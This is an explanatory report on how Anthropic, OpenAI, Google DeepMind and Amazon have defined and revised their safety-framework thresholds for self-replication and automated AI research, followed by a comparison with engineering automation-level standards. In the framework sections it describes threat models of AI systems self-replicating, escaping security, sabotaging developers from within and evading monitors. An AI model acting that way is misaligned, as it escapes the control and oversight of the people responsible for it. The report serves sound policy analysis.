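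Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no replication threshold and no checkpoint. Its nearest threshold is "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", which was renamed "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" by version 3.4 but kept the same definition. Anthropic had begun to shift its attention to sabotage by May 2025, when it described the main danger at AI R&D-4 as AI systems sabotaging the company from within.

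### OpenAI: one category becomes three

In the beta edition of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI (2023) placed replication, AI research and general independence in a single category called Model Autonomy, which had four levels:

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when explicitly told to |
| Medium | Chain varied actions together and acquire resources, for example by completing a paid freelance job; or do well-specified coding tasks in a simple repository |
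| High | Do open-ended machine learning work on a production codebase that is a significant step towards self-improvement |
| Critical | Survive and replicate "in the wild" at a profit with minimal instruction; or copy itself out past current security; or do AI research fully autonomously |

These levels combine several abilities. Medium includes earning money, High is entirely about research engineering, and a model can reach Critical by any of three routes. A model that could run a research programme but could not keep up the payments on a rented server would have the same rating as one with the opposite skills. OpenAI said it had grouped risks partly for operational efficiency and to keep the list short, and it called its thresholds speculative.

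In April 2025 OpenAI split its autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation became Research Categories. Only AI self-improvement kept its levels. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that the research areas did not yet meet its criteria for tracking and that it was still developing threat models and tests for them. The split fixed the old scale's main fault, which was that evidence about research skill and evidence about replication counted towards the same rating.

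OpenAI also removed Low and Medium, so that the two remaining thresholds would each correspond to specific commitments. This changed what "High" means. Under the beta, OpenAI scored models both before and after safeguards, and it could deploy only those that scored Medium or below after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Since 2025, High has described a capability, and OpenAI can deploy a High model once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The beta already allowed OpenAI to deploy a model that was High before safeguards and Medium after them, so much of the apparent loosening comes from grading the model at a different stage.

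Press coverage shows how the new labels could mislead. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists self-replication among several "new" research categories that OpenAI was adding. The category was new, but the framework had included the danger at its highest level since 2023. Fortune reported that some experts praised the revision's stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication, while others had concerns about the revision.

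### Google DeepMind: from autonomy to misalignment

The first *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2024), published in May 2024, included autonomy as one of four domains. The autonomy domain had one level, for a model that could acquire resources and use them "to run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". The company classed this as a misuse risk, focusing mainly on what people might do with such a model, and left misaligned AI for a possible future version. It had not yet matched the level to particular safeguards, but it promised a response plan for any model whose test results suggested that it was near the level. If safeguards were not ready in time, the company would pause deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise testing.

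Google DeepMind removed the autonomy domain after less than nine months. In a footnote to its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025), the company explained that the new misalignment section covered most of the advanced risk. For misuse, it judged that a self-replicating model needed no heightened deployment safeguards and that security at about RAND's SL2, the second-lowest grade, would be adequate. The announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), presented the misalignment section as an advance on a framework that had mostly dealt with misuse, but did not mention the removal of the autonomy level.

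The 2025 replacement, an early form of today's stealth level, measures different abilities from the 2024 level. A model that openly rented servers and filled them with copies of itself would have reached the 2024 level but not necessarily the 2025 one. The reverse would be true of a model that was good at evading its monitors but could not manage a payment account.

After that, the definition barely changed, but its consequences changed twice. In version 2.0 it was a Critical Capability Level, and the matching safeguard was automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in high-stakes deployments. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) kept the definition but made the section "illustrative only" because the approach was so new. Under that version, the company "may" apply monitoring, and the level had no criteria for acceptable risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier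 Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) changed one verb in the definition and made it a Tracked Capability Level, the less severe of the framework's two classes. The reclassification restored a duty to judge the remaining risk. Version 3.1 no longer includes a higher level for models that could undermine control even while monitored.

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described version 3.0 as an expansion of the company's approach to misalignment. They had some grounds for this, because the company had begun to require safety cases before large-scale internal use of models that reached its AI research levels. This moved some of the protection against misalignment to another part of the framework. They later explained the tracked levels as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

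Google DeepMind also dropped the word "autonomy" from the names of its levels. Version 2.0 still had a "cyber autonomy" level and a "Machine Learning R&D autonomy" level. By version 3.0, the first was gone and the second had become "ML R&D automation".

### One finding under every edition

Suppose testers find that a model can, with minimal instruction, replicate itself on the internet by earning money, renting servers, installing copies of itself on them and keeping the copies running. The table shows what each edition would require based on that finding alone.

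| Edition | Status of replication | Duty triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Threshold | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Part of a checkpoint for autonomous capabilities | More testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | A danger that the checkpoint warns of; the test is a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks | At the checkpoint: aim to be at or near ASL-3 security, publish an update, test for the research thresholds and other risks |
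| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4, February to July 2026 | No threshold | None |
| OpenAI beta, December 2023 | Critical level of Model Autonomy | No further development unless safeguards reduce the risk to High; no deployment unless they reduce it to Medium |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Research Category | None that is binding; more research and possible promotion to a Tracked Category |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | Autonomy level 1 | Response plan; a hold or extra steps if safeguards are not ready |
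| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Level removed | None; SL2 security judged adequate |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 and 3.1, September 2025 and April 2026 | No level | None |

In June 2024, all three companies would have had to respond to this finding. By May 2025, replication alone would not have required any of them to strengthen its safeguards. The sharpest change was at OpenAI, where the same result would have stopped development in March 2025 but led only to more research in May.

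Other rules might still cover the model, but each depends on some further fact about it. If it spread by hacking, the thresholds for cyberattacks could apply. If it hid what it was doing, it might reach Google DeepMind's stealth level or Anthropic's sabotage threshold. A copy that its owners could not shut down would presumably count as loss of control under the second framework that OpenAI published in May 2026.

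The change also affects how to interpret an announcement that a new model met no threshold for replication. In early 2025, such an announcement from OpenAI would have been evidence about the model. A few months later, it would have been true of any model, because the threshold no longer existed.

### Learning or loosening?

There is a good case that the companies changed their terms because they were learning. They warned from the start that their frameworks were provisional, and some of the early terms were plainly poor. OpenAI's four levels mixed unrelated skills, and Anthropic has said that its first threshold was a placeholder. A developer that kept a threshold it believed to be mistaken would waste effort on the wrong danger. Not every revision weakened the rules. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in the same edition that demoted replication, OpenAI began to study sandbagging,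 and Google DeepMind extended its safety cases to internal use.

All three companies demoted replication within about six months, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that they had learned the same lesson, because they read and cite one another's frameworks and gave different reasons. Anthropic concluded that the abilities it had described did not warrant ASL-3 safeguards, Google DeepMind concluded that another section covered most of the risk, and OpenAI concluded that the danger was not yet well enough understood. OpenAI's reason is the least convincing as grounds for removing a duty, since poor understanding of a severe danger is also a reason to keep a cautious threshold until something better is ready.

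Anthropic also relaxed some commitments around the time they would have begun to apply. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, and in May it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, which is roughly when the promise would have mattered. Also in May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, arguing that theft by a few employees contributed little to the risks. This may be right, and Anthropic still required a check that any model under ASL-3 did not need ASL-4. But a commitment made years ahead is useful mainly because it still applies when it becomes inconvenient, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer changed its terms to correct a mistake or to avoid an inconvenient commitment.

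In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a member of Anthropic's staff, writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company always had the right to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. The staff member also concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The revisions therefore broke no promise, strictly speaking, but the original commitments were weaker than many people took them to be.

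Developers probably made most of these changes because they had learned more, especially when they redefined AI Safety Levels and split up Model Autonomy. But even if every revision were an improvement, an outsider could hold a developer to its word only by knowing which definition applied on a given date, what replaced it and whether the current model would have met the old one. When statistical agencies redefine unemployment, they often publish the old and new measures side by side for a time. Developers could similarly report, for a year or so after retiring a threshold, whether new models would have reached it.

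The developers' records of changes vary in quality. Anthropic's is the fullest, with dated entries and reasons going back to 2023, but it has no specific entry for the renaming of the sabotage threshold. That change probably falls under the "minor terminology changes" of May 2026. Google DeepMind lists the main changes in version 3.1 but gives only dates and links for earlier editions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's own list of changes because it was incomplete.

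## Do the thresholds for automated AI research mark the same point?

When Anthropic, OpenAI and Google demoted replication, all three kept a full threshold for automated AI research, and Amazon has one too. They share a worry about a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which speed up the research further, until new dangers arrive sooner than anyone can test for them. Their thresholds still mark different points, even though this is where agreement would be most expected. Some of their tests are based on whether AI could replace the researchers, and others on whether progress has sped up. The two companies that put a number on the speed-up chose different ones, twofold and fivefold.

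### The definitions

Anthropic's threshold applies to systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which is easier to assess, probably suits current systems best and could quickly lead to the dangers in other fields.

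Either of two findings meets Anthropic's threshold. The first is that its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities as a whole improving twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research or engineering, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial share of the doubling. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

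OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs is enough for Critical. The "leading indicator" is an agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The "lagging indicator" is a generational improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. The framework calls for tighter security at High and a halt to development at Critical.

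Google also has two levels, but neither is simply a stronger form of the other. A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate, though Google gives no figure for "substantially". A model reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" could mean that automating one team is enough, or that the model must be able to automate whichever team it is given. Anthropic's threshold doesn't have this ambiguity because it requires the replacement of everyone.

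Amazon's 2025 threshold covers AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate frontier development, but it includes no cost limit or test of speed. Microsoft's broad "advanced autonomy" scale has no level specific to AI research, so it has no clear counterpart among the other developers' thresholds.

### How Anthropic reworded its threshold in 2026

In early February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the lower of its two AI research thresholds. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced both thresholds with a single one.

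The new speed test was originally whether AI would compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean gains in AI capabilities or in researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified capabilities and changed the baseline from the 2018–2024 rate to the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic described the revision as minor on its web page but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the policy's changelog.

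Under the new baseline, the April wording seemed to count AI progress as doubled even if it was steady or slowing, as long as it would have been much slower without AI tools. In July, Anthropic decided that this should not count, because if other factors keep slowing progress as fast as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue as before. Version 3.4 therefore added the comparison with the fastest past pace. It also requires that further acceleration "seems likely", whereas the April text required only that it "could" follow. Anthropic said it wants to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

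The July change fits that purpose, since a steady trend is not a runaway one. It is less suited to another concern, that people may no longer understand how the next model was made if AI does most of the research. This could happen even when progress is no faster than before, and a threshold for runaway progress would give no warning of it.

### Twofold and fivefold

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, developers use three times as much computing power in a baseline year, and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The result is a ninefold "effective scale-up", meaning that the old methods would have needed nine times the computing power to do as well. Gains from successive years multiply, so doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) effective scale-up in one year.

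A developer that progresses at *s* times the baseline rate achieves a scale-up of 9 to the power *s* in a year. OpenAI's threshold is the same progress in one-fifth of the time, which means five baseline years of progress in one year, or a scale-up of 9 to the fifth power.

| Pace | Scale-up in three months | Scale-up in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Double (Anthropic's threshold) | 3-fold | 81-fold |
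| Two and a half times | 3.9-fold | 243-fold |
| Five times (OpenAI's Critical) | 15.6-fold | 59,049-fold |

The one-year figures exaggerate the difference, because OpenAI's threshold requires the faster pace for only several months. The three-month figures are a fairer comparison, and by that measure OpenAI's threshold is still about five times as far along as Anthropic's.

The gap is larger for algorithmic progress, which AI research agents affect most directly. If computing power keeps growing threefold a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach an 81-fold scale-up, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. A 59,049-fold scale-up would require them to become 19,683 times as efficient, which is nine normal years. This arithmetic shows why Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. Even if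 it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the total scale-up would be 27-fold, or one and a half times the baseline pace.

All of this assumes that progress is exponential at a constant rate, that capability tracks effective scale-up, and that both companies start from the same baseline, here an illustrative ninefold scale-up a year. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated the average for 2018–2024 at about 35-fold a year. Doubling that rate of progress meant a scale-up of roughly 1,000-fold, more than ten times the figure for a ninefold baseline.

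The companies also use different kinds of baselines. OpenAI compares the present with 2024, a fixed year that people can look up. If 2024 was a fast year, the threshold is higher than it looks. For a developer that moved at 1.5 times its long-run pace that year, five times the 2024 pace would be 7.5 times the long-run pace. Google uses "historical rates" but doesn't date them. One of Anthropic's two baselines is the rate of progress without AI, which the company has to estimate because nobody can observe it once researchers use AI every day.

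Even a simple claim that progress has doubled is incomplete without a baseline period. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's illustrative scale, that range corresponds to a scale-up of between 17-fold and 729-fold a year. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether a company has passed a twofold threshold, but it makes a fivefold speed-up look unlikely.

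### Three invented developers

Three imaginary companies, Birch, Cedar and Maple, show how these differences would affect verdicts.

Birch's AI agents have raised its rate of progress to two and a half times its previous best, and the rate is still rising. People continue to direct the research.

Cedar is progressing at its old pace. Good ideas have become harder to find, and without AI its pace would have fallen to 40% of that. Its agents therefore multiply its progress by 2.5, as Birch's do, but this only makes up for the harder search for ideas. People direct the research at Cedar too.

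Maple has agents that could do the job of everyone on its research staff to the same standard, but at eight times the cost, so it leaves them switched off and its research progresses at the same pace as before.

| Threshold | Birch: 2.5 times as fast | Cedar: steady only because of AI | Maple: replacement at eight times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.1 (April 2026) | Met | Arguably met | Not met |
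| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Met | Not met | Not met |
| OpenAI High | Probably met | Probably met | Unclear: the ability exists, but it has had no effect |
| OpenAI Critical | Not met | Not met | Unclear: the agents could automate research, but are not superhuman |
| Google, acceleration | Met, on any natural reading of "substantially" | Not met | Not met |
| Google, automation | Not met | Not met | Not met |
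| Amazon | Not met | Not met | Probably met |

Birch is the case most people have in mind when they talk about AI speeding up AI research, and it gets the most agreement. But the consequences would differ greatly between Anthropic and OpenAI. Birch would be past Anthropic's only research threshold. At OpenAI, it would require tighter security, but its pace could double again before it reached the level that halts development.

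Cedar would be easy to overlook because a chart of its models' capabilities would continue along the old line, although 60% of its progress now depends on AI. OpenAI's High level would probably detect this because it measures how much help researchers get, regardless of their results. Cedar also shows a weakness in Anthropic's reason for the July change. If the cause of Cedar's slowdown went away, perhaps because better chips arrived, its progress would rise almost at once to two and a half times the old pace, without any improvement in its agents. The slowdown might well last, as Anthropic assumes, but a safety policy should not depend on that assumption.

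Whether Maple's agents meet each threshold can depend on what they cost to run. If that cost halved every year, it would fall from eight times the cost of the staff to five times in about eight months, and to the same cost in three years. Without becoming any more skilled, the same agents would pass Amazon's threshold now, Anthropic's next summer and Google's more than two years after that. A cost limit is reasonable because agents that are too expensive to use do not accelerate anything. But research is not always limited by money. Top researchers are scarce at any salary, while an agent can be copied thousands of times and run through the night, so a rich company or a government in a hurry might gladly pay eight times as much.

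### OpenAI's High rating and its distant Critical level

OpenAI released two models on November 17, 2026. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, so of the three ratings, only the one for self-improvement differs.

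In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two company goals that sound like further thresholds: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither is a level in the *Preparedness Framework* or has a fixed place on its scale. An intern sounds junior to the mid-career engineer in the definition of High, but a research intern might be expected to try out ideas, whereas an engineer may mainly build what others have thought of. A model could therefore meet either description without meeting the other. Treating the 2028 goal as a forecast of Critical would likewise be a guess. The goals also serve a different purpose from the levels, since OpenAI wants to reach the goals, while the levels are supposed to trigger precautions.

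The Critical level can be criticized for coming too late. Its lagging indicator requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. Three months at that rate would equal 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, and the duty to halt would begin only afterwards. A company moving at four times the 2024 pace would have no obligations beyond those at High. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) describes the general problem that benchmarks reveal a faster trend only after the research behind it is finished, so a safety decision that waits for them comes after the work it is meant to govern.

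The Critical threshold is also hard to measure. A "generational" improvement has no fixed size, and OpenAI decides when a model counts as a new generation. There is also no accepted test for whether an agent is a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has headings for evaluations of Critical capability in biology and in cybersecurity. Under self-improvement, it names evaluations only for the High level, though it also includes some "additional informational assessments".

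The framework's design partly answers this concern. A superhuman research agent would be enough to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, so the company does not have to wait for the lagging indicator, and the High level already requires security measures earlier. A high bar is also easier to defend when meeting it halts development. But the leading indicator, which is supposed to provide the early warning, is the vaguer of the two and so harder to measure. OpenAI could make the Critical rules take effect earlier, without rewriting the threshold, by treating research as it treated cybersecurity earlier in 2026, when it applied those rules because it could not rule the capability out.

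### Anthropic's threshold, met without a model

In the paperwork for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold, and Zinner traced the wording through three versions. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

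Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest release, is dated one day earlier. In this safety document, which accompanies the model, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the system card covers one model, while the filing rests on a forecast of the company's overall progress. The policy allows a forecast, since it counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". The system card is arguably harder to interpret than the filing, because the speed test concerns the pace of progress across many models and no single model can pass or fail it. A system card can directly address only the part of the threshold about whether the model could replace the research staff, and Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing so.

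The expected doubling would have been a small step from what Anthropic had already measured. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted version that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. On the illustrative ninefold scale, a factor of 1.97 corresponds to a 76-fold scale-up, and the threshold requires 81-fold. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the line, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Because Anthropic was so close in July and saw its pace still rising, it could reasonably expect to pass 2 soon.

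Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A threshold that counts expected acceleration can be triggered earlier than OpenAI's lagging indicator, but outsiders cannot check a forecast as they might check a record of past acceleration.

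It is also unclear which duties the determination triggers. For the threshold itself, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious conduct by people or AI systems. It also plans to make its own testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined.

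Some of Anthropic's firmer promises, however, apply only to "highly capable" models, those that have crossed this threshold, and Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming a model that crossed it. On a literal reading of the policy, the company may have no highly capable model yet, in which case its promise of a full outside review for heavily redacted Risk Reports would not apply. The plans for the threshold do include outside review of Risk Reports, so the two parts of the policy suggest different answers about whether review is required. The promise to delay development when Anthropic is clearly ahead is broader. It also covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop", so expecting to develop one soon could trigger it. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

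Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Meeting the threshold for automated AI research does not by itself require such a pause, but since April Anthropic's policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause in cases its commitments do not cover.

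Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), has proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". He presents the proposal as an early outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic and OpenAI already use similar phrases for different points. Anthropic's twofold test is meant to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", while OpenAI places a model that can recursively improve itself at Critical, where the speed test is fivefold. A legislator who took up the proposal would have to choose a number and a baseline, and could find at least two of each in the companies' definitions.

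## How do standards bodies define levels of autonomy?

Engineers were grading automation decades before AI companies wrote safety frameworks. Their scales cover undersea robots, aircraft, unmanned vehicles and cars, and most grade how a person and a machine divide a task rather than how capable the machine is. The engineering association SAE International publishes the best-known scale, which covers driving, and deliberately avoids the word "autonomous" in it. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC use "autonomy" only for systems that can change their own goals or field of use. Under either convention, most of what AI developers call autonomy would be classed as automation.

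### Ten levels for undersea robots

In the 1970s, a person had to guide the arms and sensors of a remotely operated undersea vehicle, but computers were becoming small and cheap enough to do some of this work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed ten ways to divide the work between the person and the computer. The table uses the later wording from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000).

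| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
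| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 concern how much the computer helps with a choice, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. The middle of the scale therefore measures how much autonomy the computer is granted, while the upper part mostly measures oversight. No level requires competence, so a faulty controller that ignores its operator is at level 10.

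The programmer with the coding agent would be at level 5 in the afternoon, when the agent runs only the commands she approves. Overnight she would be at about level 8, because she finds out what it did only when she opens the log.

A single number also hides differences in how far each part of a job is automated. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore separated four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. ExxonMobil's assistant for field reports, for example, does much of the reading and analysis, suggests choices and implements nothing, so a middling overall level would describe none of its functions correctly. The four-function model is meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and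 can give the operator new coordination work.

The US aviation regulator's design standard also includes a table of automation levels, in its chapter *Automation* (FAA, 2003). The chapter recommends that an automated system keep its user informed of its mode, intent, function and output. A system at levels 8 to 10 of the older scale would not reliably do this, so a designer who followed the recommendation would in effect stop at level 7.

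### SAE's six levels for driving

SAE first published J3016, its levels of driving automation, in 2014. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021).

The levels depend on three definitions. The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes strategic choices, such as where and when to go. The *fallback* is taking over the driving or bringing the car to a stable stop when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design. The *operational design domain* is the conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as motorways, daylight or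 speeds below a certain limit.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
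| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Any that a typically skilled driver could manage |

Readers had the most trouble distinguishing Level 3 from Level 4, and SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer explanation of the difference first among the changes in the current edition. For example, a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams might come upon a crash scene it cannot handle. At Level 3, it prompts the user to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user responds. At Level 4, it must be able to reach a safe stop by itself, even if the person in the driver's seat is asleep. A feature that can usually do this but sometimes needs the user is still at Level 3.

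A level describes the feature in use rather than the whole car. One car might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Automatic emergency braking is not rated above Level 0, because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a level. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the person who must take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, although a test driver supervises it. The scale therefore describes who is supposed to do what, which makes it closest to granted autonomy combined with a duty of oversight. AI developers, by contrast, have to test whether a model has reached a capability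 threshold.

The levels also do not rank technical skill. A Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build than the Level 4 airport shuttles that have operated on enclosed tracks for decades. SAE therefore calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers name categories without ranking them, and it rejects fractional levels such as 2.5.

### Why SAE avoids "autonomous"

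SAE has advised against the word "autonomous" since the first edition of J3016, its taxonomy of driving automation, according to the association's magazine, SAE Update (2022). SAE's main objection is that the word's meaning had drifted. Researchers in robotics and AI had long used it for systems with both the ability and the authority to make decisions independently, but others then stretched it to cover any automated function. By 2021, some people used it only for Level 5, some used it for every level, and some US state laws used it for roughly Level 3 and above.

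The word "autonomous" also obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help. SAE calls a car that needs data from other vehicles or a control centre cooperative rather than autonomous. Finally, autonomy in law means self-government, and even a Level 5 car is not autonomous in that sense because it goes where its passenger tells it to.

These objections apply to AI safety documents too. "Ability and authority" combines autonomous capability with granted autonomy, which developers often need to distinguish in these documents. An agent that relies on a remote model, web searches and other agents is also hardly self-sufficient. But SAE could easily drop the word because it was describing one familiar activity and could use "driving automation" instead. AI developers have no equally short name for a model's ability to work for days on an open-ended project.

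### NIST's three axes for unmanned systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led work on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a scheme for drones and ground robots. It assesses a system on three axes: how independent it is of people, how complex its mission is, and how difficult its environment is. In an article for VentureBeat, Sean Falconer of the software company Confluent applies the idea to AI agents. He says an agent that sorts files in one folder is less autonomous than one that carries out a complex task across the open internet, even if people supervise both equally closely.

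SAE's levels, by contrast, don't depend on how difficult the task is. The enclosed airport shuttle is at Level 4 because it needs so little from people. ALFUS would give it a high score for independence and low scores for the difficulty of its mission and environment, which is more informative about what the shuttle can do than the SAE level alone.

The drawback is that the three scores are hard to combine into a single meaningful number. Suppose that, on invented scores out of 10, the shuttle gets 10 for independence, 1 for its mission and 1 for its environment, while a bomb-disposal robot under close remote control gets 2, 5 and 5. Both average 4, although they are very different systems. The separate scores are more useful than their average, but it is harder to write a law around three scores than around a single level.

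### ISO and IEC: autonomy as the power to change goals

ISO/IEC 22989, the general vocabulary standard for AI, dates from 2022, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it the following year. It defines an AI agent broadly, as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. A system is automated if it works without human intervention under specified conditions. It is heteronomous if it operates under external intervention, control or oversight. It is autonomous only if it can change its intended domain of use or its goals without external intervention, control or oversight.

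The standard arranges systems from no automation, through several degrees of automation, to autonomy. Most of the names match SAE's, but some of the meanings differ:

| Name | SAE J3016, for driving | ISO/IEC 22989, for AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation | System steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road | Some sub-functions run automatically under an outside agent's control |
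| Conditional automation | System drives; a user is ready to take over | System performs a specific job; an outside agent is ready to take over |
| High automation | System drives and handles its own fallback, in limited conditions | System performs parts of its mission without intervention |
| Full automation | The same, without limits on conditions | System performs its entire mission without intervention |
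| Autonomy | No such level | System can change its domain of use or goals without intervention, control or oversight |

SAE classes a driverless taxi that works only in one city centre as high automation, and explicitly rejects the term "full automation" for such a vehicle. But the taxi would seem to qualify as full automation under ISO/IEC 22989, because carrying passengers around that centre is its entire mission.

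The ISO/IEC vocabulary differs more from AI developers' usage. Under its definitions, a model with what OpenAI calls long-range autonomy would be highly automated, not autonomous, if it was pursuing a goal that someone had given it, however long it worked unaided. It would be autonomous if it dropped that goal and chose another, with nobody able to intervene. A company that advertised an "autonomous agent" in the ISO/IEC sense would therefore be describing something close to what safety frameworks call loss of control.

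The ISO/IEC definition is clear in principle but difficult to apply to agents. If a shop owner tells an agent to increase sales and the agent decides to start a newsletter, it may have adopted a new goal or only found a means to the old one. Agents make such choices all the time, and the definition does not settle which ones count as new goals.

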